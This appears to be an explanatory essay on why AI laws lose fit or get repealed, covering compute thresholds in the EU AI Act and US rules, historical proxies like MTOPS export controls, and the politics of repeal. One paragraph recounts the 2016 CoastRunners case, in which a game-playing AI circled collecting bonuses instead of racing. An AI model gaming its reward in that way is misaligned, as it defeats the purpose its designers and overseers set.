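# Why laws on AI are hard to make last, and who has the right to decide what they say

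## What does it mean for a rule on AI to last?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) govern how companies may build, sell and use AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls the European Union's AI Act of 2024 the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, but several states have passed their own laws, some of them aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The people who write such rules have to make assumptions about what the technology can do, who builds it, which office will enforce the rule and whether the next government will keep it. With AI, these assumptions can go out of date in months, while a law may take years to write.

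A rule can fail because it stops having effect, as when a legislature repeals it, a government postpones it, or the people it binds ignore it and nobody stops them. A rule can also fail while fully in force, because it no longer serves the purpose its makers wrote it for. It has then lost its fit, which is how closely the cases it covers match the ones its makers meant it to cover.

A 20-mile-an-hour limit on a street with a primary school serves its purpose while the school is open and the police enforce the limit. If the school moves to the next street and the council leaves the signs up, the rule is still in force but does no good, because drivers slow down for an empty building while the children cross a road that has no limit. If the school stays but the council takes the signs down because drivers complain, the rule is gone while the reason for it remains. If the school closes for good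 and the council then removes the signs, the rule is also gone, but nobody is worse off.

A durable rule stays in force and keeps serving its purpose as conditions change, which may well require someone to change the rule. A council that moves its school signs when the school moves, for example, changes the rule so that it still serves its purpose. How long a rule survives cannot be the only measure of durability, because it would rate a council that forgot its signs after the school closed above one that removed them.

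A law can remain in force after it has stopped making sense. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example from US air-quality law. Congress tied certain requirements to a standard for ozone and made no allowance for the standard to change, even though the same statute obliges the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. After an update, it would be absurd to enforce the old requirements as written.

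A more recent case shows why it helps to distinguish the two kinds of failure. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. Those duties now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay has only given the EU more time. One can disagree with her about the burden and still accept the distinction, because a later start date does not change what a duty covers.

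### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in his chapter of the 2011 volume. He documented exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge, and argued that the law rests on "a static rather than a dynamic view of society and technology". He also argued that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower in recent decades, widening the gap further.

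Some problems then have no rule, and others have a rule written for an earlier technology. Wallach and Marchant go further in *Toward the Agile and Comprehensive International Governance of AI*, predicting that a regulation that officials rush into place will likely be "obsolete by the time the ink dries". This is too strong as a general prediction. The AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, and it still describes a practice that lawmakers wanted to prevent and that governments or companies could adopt.

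Other parts of the same Act support Marchant's view. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and had no definition of general-purpose AI. ChatGPT was released after that draft. Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that the omission troubled negotiators throughout the talks, and that they were still fighting over frontier models in the final weeks.

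David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a different difficulty in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that people can control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The consequences are hard to know early because they depend on what people do with the technology. Much of the harm shows only after someone has turned it into products, others have bought them, and firms and households have changed their habits around them. Those same changes make control harder, because by then companies have invested, customers depend on the product, and both have reason to resist.

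The Collingridge dilemma overlaps with the pacing problem, and *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats it as, in a sense, the same problem restated, but solving one would not solve the other. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but in a technology's first year it still would not know which law to pass. The dilemma can also arise when the technology hardly changes. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons for decades before the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that these gases deplete the ozone layer.

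If lawmakers act early, they are partly guessing and may write a rule that does not fit. If they wait, they know better what to write, but they face an industry with the means and motive to get the rule repealed or delayed.

The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that control often worked, if late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. One reason control worked is that a new machine may do a familiar kind of harm, such as burning fuel or leaving waste, which regulators understand before they understand the machine. They knew much less about how a nuclear disaster might unfold, but the danger came from a fairly small number of plants with competent operators, and hardly anyone opposed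 strict control in principle.

The same article lists AI among the hard cases, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers very different activities. A rule that relies on the name may cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. This seems true of AI as a whole but less true of frontier models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's law on such models reaches only about five to eight companies, which is closer to the situation of the reactor operators. The problem the article describes still applies in full to what those companies' customers do with the models.

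### Who makes a rule, and who can undo it

How easily a rule can disappear depends partly on what kind of rule it is.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. The legislature can amend or repeal it, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with a constitution. In the United States a federal statute can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. (The EU's AI Act is a statute in this sense, although its formal title is "Regulation".)

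A legislature can give a public agency the power to fill in or change parts of the law by regulation. These regulations bind people as statutes do. To change one, a US agency must usually publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. According to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, congressional legislation and agency rulemaking both happen on "time scales of years".

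An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law requires. It does not normally bind anyone outside the agency, and the agency can withdraw it far more easily than a regulation. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct, and the company can drop it. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) uses the term "soft law" for measures, such as guidelines and codes of conduct, that are not directly enforceable in law but can still create real obligations.

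The slow procedure that protects a statute from a hostile government also hinders a friendly one that wants to correct it. A company, by contrast, can update or abandon its own policy in an afternoon.

Disputes over AI law often depend on what kind of legal instrument was used. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission followed. None of the three is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that they therefore cannot override state laws.

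A rule can also move from one category to another. Large AI developers began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they identify and limit the most serious dangers of their models. California's Senate Bill 53 then required large frontier developers to publish a framework and review it every year. New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). Illinois legislators have also taken up AI in a Senate bill, SB 315.

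| Instrument | Date | Maker | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | European Parliament and Council | Applies in part; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | President Biden | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | California legislature | In force since 1 January 2026 |
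| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025 | New York legislature | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Company safety frameworks | From 2023 | AI developers | In use; SB 53 obliges large developers to publish theirs |

### How far AI moves while a law is on its way

The RAISE Act takes effect more than eighteen months after legislators voted on it in June 2025. Two measurements show roughly how the technology changed in that time.

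METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task must take a skilled person before a model fails at it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR later found an error that had inflated its recent figures, and lowered them by up to a fifth. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

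The other measurement is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). Epoch corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but a correction of that size can't explain the increase.

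Neither number measures danger, and some rules, such as one protecting employees who report safety problems, may fit as well at the end of such a period as at the beginning. Rules that depend on what models can do, or on a proxy such as the computing power used in training, are far more likely to become outdated. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a clause in a proposed federal law that would bar some state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

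### From lasting to deciding

If a rule has to change to last, someone must have the power to change it, and whoever has that power decides what the rule says. This issue came up early in the drafting of the EU's AI Act. The Act lists areas in which AI systems count as high-risk, such as law enforcement, and particular uses within each area, such as estimating whether a person will reoffend. The European Commission proposed that it be able to amend the uses. The European Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to add and remove whole areas as well.

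Emborg favoured the wider power because it would let the law adapt faster. She granted that it would somewhat weaken democratic legitimacy, meaning decision-makers' claim to have the right to make binding decisions, because the Commission could extend heavy duties to a new part of the economy without the active approval of the Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit. She answered that either body could block a change before it took effect, or take the power back. This is a real check, but it still lets unelected officials make the first move and puts the burden of objecting on the elected side.

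The same issue is unresolved in the US Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI, so that it would displace only weaker state laws. States could then keep tightening their rules as the technology changes. But someone would have to judge whether a given state law is weaker than the federal one, and Broadband Breakfast lists who would do this among the questions still to be settled.

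## How does a rule come to fit the wrong technology?

If a law simply banned dangerous AI models, developers would not know in advance which of their models it covered, and the regulator would have to argue over each one. So lawmakers usually attach legal duties to something people can see or measure, such as the amount of computing that went into a model. That feature is a proxy for the danger they want to prevent. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the word misspecification for the failure that follows when a rule's proxy does not track its purpose.

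The word comes from research on AI systems. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to set up, and assumed that a high score would come from finishing quickly. The program scored more by driving in tight circles and repeatedly picking up the same bonuses. It crashed into other boats, sometimes caught fire and never finished the race. The researchers had specified a different goal from the one they had in mind, and noticed only when they watched the program play.

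Something similar can happen with a law. Its makers have a purpose, but the text they write relies on a proxy for it. Officials and courts then apply that text even to things nobody had thought of when the legislature voted.

### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart popularised the example of an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule's makers had no objection to vehicles in themselves, but may have wanted to protect pedestrians, keep the air clean, keep the park quiet, or some mixture of these that they never spelled out. They chose the word "vehicle" because a park keeper can usually recognise one at a glance, whereas people would often disagree about what broke a rule against annoying other visitors.

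Suppose the rule's only purpose was to spare visitors diesel fumes. The rule also keeps out electric cars, which give off no fumes, so it is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover. Now suppose the purpose was to stop people playing loud music. The rule is then under-inclusive, because anyone can carry a loudspeaker in by hand. It is also over-inclusive, because it bans cars whose drivers play no music. *The governance misspecification problem* takes both terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer.

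Hart used the example to illustrate ambiguity. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people can disagree about a bicycle or a toy car. Settling these cases may take time and legal fees, but the rule may then do exactly what its makers wanted. A perfectly clear rule can still use the wrong proxy. Careful drafting helps with ambiguity, but it helps much less with future changes. Someone who wrote the rule when all vehicles moved on land or water could have defined "vehicle" at length and still given the park keeper no sensible answer about drones.

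Some misfit between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting. Schauer's example is a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which is meant to make people drive safely. Some people drive safely at 60 and others are dangerous at 50, but a driver and a police officer can both read a speed, while they may never agree on what "drive safely" means. The Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, uses no such proxy. It declares agreements in restraint of trade illegal, and judges have to work out which ones those are. Whether a proxy is worth keeping depends on how many cases it gets wrong, how much those mistakes matter, and whether a change in the technology is adding to them.

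### Digital tape and the MP3 player

American record companies and makers of recording equipment had argued for years about whether people could lawfully copy music at home. Congress tried to settle the matter with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. People could make as many copies as they liked, but the price of digital copying equipment would include a royalty. Congress also wanted the equipment to block serial copying, in which someone makes a digital copy of a digital copy.

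Congress had in mind the digital audio tape recorder, which it expected to be in every home before long. The statute contained detailed rules for "digital audio recording devices", which it defined as machines able to copy "digital musical recordings". But it excluded from "digital musical recordings" anything stored on an object that also holds computer programs. Because a computer's hard disk holds programs, music stored on one was not a digital musical recording under the Act.

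Digital tape never caught on with households. Then the Rio arrived, an early portable MP3 player that took its music from a computer. The record companies' trade association sued the manufacturer for ignoring the Act, and the case reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Under the Act's definitions, a digital audio recording device had to be able to copy digital musical recordings. The Rio copied only from hard disks, whose contents did not count as digital musical recordings, so the court ruled that it was not such a device. The judges followed the text even though they saw that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", because any manufacturer could escape the royalty by passing the music through a computer first. According to *The governance misspecification problem*, the Act was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

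The article blames Congress for basing the rule on a machine that hardly anyone owned. That seems right, although the exclusion for computers had some merit. Without it, people might have paid a music royalty on computers bought for spreadsheets. Congress could foresee in 1992 that including computers would make the rule too broad, but it did not foresee that excluding them would leave the rule too narrow.

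In 2011, Nevada's legislature passed the first US law on driverless cars. The law defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

People can also exploit a proxy on purpose. Engineers can easily design around one that officials can easily measure. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would travel along an orbital path but come down before completing a full circuit, so it would never count as being in orbit. Nvidia did something similar after the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It altered two of its best chips to stay within the limits and sold the altered versions there. The Commerce Department banned those too a year later.

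### The supercomputer line

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of powerful computers because a foreign government could use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence for exports above a set level. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), dates the first level, 195 MTOPS, to 1992, but *The governance misspecification problem* gives 1991. From 1996 the level depended on the destination. The later rows below give the level for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

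| Date | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The last level is about 970 times the first, so the level doubled almost ten times in ten or eleven years, or about once every 12 or 13 months, depending on which starting date one accepts. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, counts seven revisions from 1993 onwards, most of them in the last two years.

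Officials had to keep raising the line because ordinary computers kept reaching it. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that when the controls began, only a few supercomputers existed, and their power was in the low hundreds of MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the original line of 195. If the government had kept that line, it would have had to license ordinary office computers.

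Raising the threshold could stop the rule from covering computers it didn't need to, but it did nothing about clusters, because MTOPS measured only a single machine. By the late 1990s people could link many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, to work on a single problem. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 1999 that buyers in China were doing this with less powerful computers. In 2000 and 2001 the audit office, the Defense Science Board and a Washington think tank all called for an end to MTOPS as the measure.

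Clusters may not have defeated the purpose of the controls as thoroughly as they defeated the measure. The State Department told GAO that clustering had made powerful computers impossible to control effectively. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a purpose-built supercomputer, and experts had told the auditors that home-made clusters could be harder to run than to build. The controls may still have slowed some weapons programmes, even when the number they relied on no longer reflected the computing power a determined buyer could assemble.

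The auditors were more critical of how officials chose the number. Defense officials told them that the level of 190,000 MTOPS was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on the military uses of such computers. Computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The market forecast was also wrong. The president's justification named ten companies as sellers of 190,000-MTOPS servers in early 2002, but by May the auditors had found only one that was making them.

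The controls thus stopped serving their purpose partly because of the revisions meant to keep them up to date. The computing power needed to design a warhead stayed roughly the same as commercial computers got faster. If the aim was to hinder weapons design, a threshold that rose with the market allowed the sale of machines powerful enough to do it. If the aim was to keep American forces ahead of their rivals, or to avoid penalising American firms for sales that foreign competitors would make anyway, raising the threshold made sense. The auditors had already complained in 2000 that the government had not made clear which security interests it was protecting at each level.

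A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995. The unit lasted another decade, partly because Congress had written it into a defence act for 1998. The president could raise the threshold, but the Commerce Department maintained that replacing the unit would require a new law. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international group that coordinates export controls, adopted a different measure in December 2005, and the United States followed in 2006.

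### From uses to computing power

The EU's draft AI Act was a poor fit for some AI systems before lawmakers had finished writing it. The European Commission's 2021 draft, which predated ChatGPT, sorted AI systems by risk, from unacceptable through high to limited, based largely on what each system was for. This is reasonable for hiring or credit-scoring software, because its makers know how it will be used. It works badly for a large language model, which can draft a poem, debug a program or be built into another company's hiring software. Such a model has no single use to sort it by, and the company that trains it may never learn what most customers do with it.

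During the negotiations, the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the products of the French company Mistral. The duties in this chapter depend on what a model can do, so the negotiators needed a proxy for capability, and they chose training compute.

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until its output improves. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Article 51 of the Act (reproduced by ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on duties beyond those for all general-purpose models.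 The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, according to its July 2025 guidelines (republished by PPC Land, 2025).

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently found the same amount of computing more worrying in biology than in general. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

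These thresholds measure the total amount of computation rather than the speed of the machine, so they apply equally whether one computer does the work or a cluster of ten thousand does. But they measure the danger lawmakers fear only indirectly. They use computation as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for danger, and each of these links can weaken as the technology changes.

### More models cross the line

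The compute used to train frontier models has grown about four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that matches the largest model when it is set will be a tenth of what the largest model uses about eighteen months later. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP started at only a fifth of that.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross each threshold. They started from the total computing available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for customers. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern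 of 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold.

They expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 to exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. (Both ranges are 90% intervals.) In April 2025, estimates based on Epoch AI data put the counts at about 30 and 2. The median forecasts therefore imply that the count will grow more than fivefold at the EU threshold and about fortyfold at the American one in under four years. A year into that period, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

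The number of models the AI Act will bind could be lower or higher than these figures. It could be lower because some models will never reach the European market, and it is unclear whether the Act treats image and video generators as general-purpose models. It could be higher because the forecast relies on a database of notable models, which misses obscure ones, and ignores companies that take on duties by modifying someone else's model. The growth rate also depends partly on judgement. Kumar and Manning had two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold growth a year, and gave the lower one three times the weight.

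If the forecast is roughly right, a regulator who planned for a few dozen models will face well over a hundred. Some will be several years behind the frontier, and their makers may be paying for safety work on models that no longer worry anybody.

One remedy would be a threshold that rises with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and found that the median stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan for. But a moving threshold has the same weakness as the supercomputer controls. Suppose that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It could still give that help once its competitors were a hundred times larger, but the threshold would no longer cover it. A moving threshold is better suited to the worry that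 the largest models may have abilities nobody has seen before, so whether a threshold should move depends on which worry the law is meant to address.

### Less computing for the same capability

As more models cross the line, developers also learn to train equally capable models with less arithmetic. Suppose that a certain level of skill takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, which is the American line. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold every year, it falls 27-fold in three years, to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If they cut it sixfold a year, it falls 216-fold, to about 4.6 × 10^23. Either way, a model could then reach the same level of skill while staying well below even the European line of 10^25. The requirement falls below that line after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster.

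It is very uncertain how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance is falling. *The governance misspecification problem* cites one case in which the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Some of that 200-fold drop came from cheaper hardware. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, hardware accounts for a factor of four, and the computing needed fell about fiftyfold, or 2.7-fold a year. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was falling fourfold a year. With the same allowance for hardware, the computing needed was falling about 2.8-fold a year.

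The two results are close, but that may be luck, since one is for a small classifier and the other is a broad average for language models. Neither measures the abilities that lawmakers fear most. Differences in the rate also compound, so after three years the threefold and sixfold assumptions differ by a factor of eight. A regulator who chose the wrong one could set a threshold eight times too high or too low.

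Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by using more computing each time someone uses it, for instance by letting it reason at length or try many answers and keep the best. This computing, called inference compute, adds nothing to the training total. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute often helps as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in training compute. He estimates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, if given 10,000 times the usual computing on a task, could perform like one trained with 10^27. At the low end of the range, it would still match one trained with 10^26. So a model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold could perform like one trained with ten times the threshold or more.

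This does not work for every model or every task. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computing adds nothing, and getting past it takes research. The benefit is greatest for problems with checkable answers or many steps, such as mathematics and programming. It is also expensive, since the user pays for the extra computing every time. The expense deters mass misuse more than it deters a single determined attacker, who may need a very good answer only once. The plateaus have also been rising. Ord notes that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model.

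In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that neither the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110 nor the UK's plans for frontier AI deal with the computing done when a model is used. He also cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. Besides using more computing when the model runs, a developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, or expand an existing model into a larger one.

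Lawmakers could try to count inference compute as well, but Ord sees a serious difficulty. Users determine how much computing goes into a task, so the threshold would have to identify dangerous uses rather than dangerous models. The same model would be below the line for a customer who wants a recipe and above it for one who leaves it running all night on a hard problem, and its developer could not know in advance which rules applied. As a compromise, Ord suggests keeping the existing line and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that have had extra training to make good use of long running times. This would close part of the gap, but it would make the law more complicated and its boundary less obvious.

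### Why keep a threshold that erodes?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, accepts most of these criticisms. It adds that image, text and video models use very different amounts of computing, and that training compute cannot show how widely people will use a model. Compute is also getting harder to count, according to the report, because developers now train models on text written by other models, and it is unclear whose total should include the computing used to write that text. The report still finds that compute has advantages over other measures.

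Developers can measure the amount of computation used to train a model by fairly well-established methods, and companies that run data centres may be able to check the figure. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, since they have to budget for it. This matters because if a law tells developers how to handle their training data, they need to know before training whether the law applies to them, and a test on the finished model would come too late.

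For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues think that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, works best as a simple first filter that picks out models for a closer look without settling how dangerous they are. Ansari agrees, although he cites Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who doubts that training compute tracks risk consistently enough to be of much use.

When the threshold is treated as a filter, missing a dangerous model becomes a worse error than catching a harmless one. Examining a harmless model and letting it go takes some money and staff time, but a dangerous model that the filter misses is never examined. This suggests that the line should be fairly low and that the duties it triggers should at first be light, such as notifying the regulator or reporting test results. It also suggests that, if the regulator can hire enough people to examine the models above the line, their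 growing number is a less serious problem than the growing capability of models below it, since more staff can't help with models that the filter never picks out.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate models that fall below the 10^25 threshold, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to risky ones. In deciding, the Commission can consider the size of the model and its training data, its test results and how many people use it. But someone has to notice the model first, and if a small developer trained it with an efficient method, that may not happen until the model is already in use.

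### What could replace compute

The most familiar alternative is company size. Many laws exempt small businesses, and governments already know how to check revenue or count employees. Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on size for AI. Some developers of very capable models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, are fairly small, so a rule based on revenue or staff could miss them. It could also catch a large bank or carmaker that is only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by placing its heaviest duties only on developers that have both trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. But this makes the first problem worse, because a company that earns less escapes those duties even if its model is dangerous.

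Lawmakers could base the threshold on spending instead of compute. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used a threshold of $100 million in training costs. A dollar figure is easy to understand, but developers pay different prices for the same computing, so their spending is hard to compare. As prices fall, a model that once cost more than the threshold can also be trained for less than it, just as better algorithms can bring a model under a compute threshold.

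Tests of what a model can do come much closer to a rule's purpose. A regulator worried that a model will help people break into computer systems can have experts measure how well it finds weaknesses in software. A model that does well falls under the rule, however little computing it took to train. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach promising, but they doubt that enough trustworthy tests exist yet. Developers and governments would have to agree on which dangers to test for and what score is too high. Tests also become outdated. METR's tasks, for example, can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. And a developer can't learn the result until there is a model to test.

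A law could also regulate models based on their effect on the world, such as the number of people or businesses that use them. The EU already does this for online platforms, which face stricter duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. This approach makes sense if the worry is that much of the economy will come to depend on one model, but less sense if the worry is that a model could help a handful of people do great harm. Developers also can't know how many users a model will have until after release, and those that let anyone download their model may never know.

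Whatever measure a rule uses, somebody has to apply it. Bommasani and colleagues recall an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and hardly any concluded that it did. Test results and training compute are easier for outsiders to check than the amount of training data. An outsider can in principle repeat a test or examine a data centre's records, but usually can't see how much data went into a model.

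Each measure fails in different cases, so using several together is better than looking for one that never fails. A workable arrangement would use compute to decide who must report to the regulator and tests to decide who must take on further duties, and would let the regulator add a model that neither measure covers. The AI Act already contains much of this, but how well it works depends partly on whether its main threshold is still sensible.

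### Has the EU moved its threshold?

The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new statute. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission was preparing to brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption that their models are risky.

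The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, Bertuzzi reported. The amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the original timetable for the duties on the largest general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In September Ansari still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force.

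The delay may do less harm than the word "outdated" suggests. The French and German proposal would address only over-inclusion. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude about half of the models that would otherwise exceed it at the end of 2028. Some of those are probably harmless, and their developers would save money. But capable models could more easily go unnoticed below a higher threshold, and the Commission would have to find and designate them one at a time.

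## Why are AI rules undone even when they still fit?

A well-chosen threshold does not protect a rule from people who want to get rid of it. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI statute of any US state, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The legislature replaced it two years later, before any of its duties took effect. Its critics had complained mainly about what it would cost them. A rule's political durability is its ability to survive such pressure, elections, and second thoughts among the people who made it.

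### New majorities

A legislature cannot normally bind its successors. Even if a law says it can never be repealed, a later majority can repeal that clause along with the rest. Patashnik and Zelizer call this a commitment problem in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. The officeholders behind a reform may change their minds, and even if they don't, people who want something else will eventually replace them. A president's order is even easier to undo, because the next president can revoke it without a majority.

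Lawmakers can try to protect a law through its design, for instance by having an agency that supports the law enforce it. Some political scientists call this stacking the deck. Patashnik and Zelizer think it helps but doubt that it can guarantee much, because opponents often win some clauses during bargaining, and later legislators can undo the design.

Roughly nine in ten US federal spending programmes last their first decade. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a finding by Berry, Burden and Howell that a programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of those years. The risk is higher when the Congress in office differs in party make-up from the one that created the programme. AI rules may be less secure, because people who receive money from a spending programme will complain if it stops, while AI rules mostly cost somebody money and the people they protect may never notice the protection.

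### Who defends a rule after it passes

Suppose a state makes employers check their hiring software for bias. An employer has to pay for lawyers and testing before the law takes effect, and probably belongs to a trade association that lobbies on such matters. The law benefits future applicants whom the software would have wrongly rejected, but they don't know who they are, and each may gain too little to bother attending a hearing. After a reform passes, the public loses interest while the groups it hurt prepare to challenge it again.

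In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed US reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines to see which lasted. Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms* that these reforms were meant to benefit the general public and had no powerful groups behind them. Patashnik found that those that lasted broke up the existing arrangements in their field and changed the politics around them.

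When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it also abolished the board that had shielded them from competition, so the airlines could not go back to it for help. But when Congress reformed taxes in 1986, it left its rules for passing tax bills unchanged, and new loopholes soon appeared.

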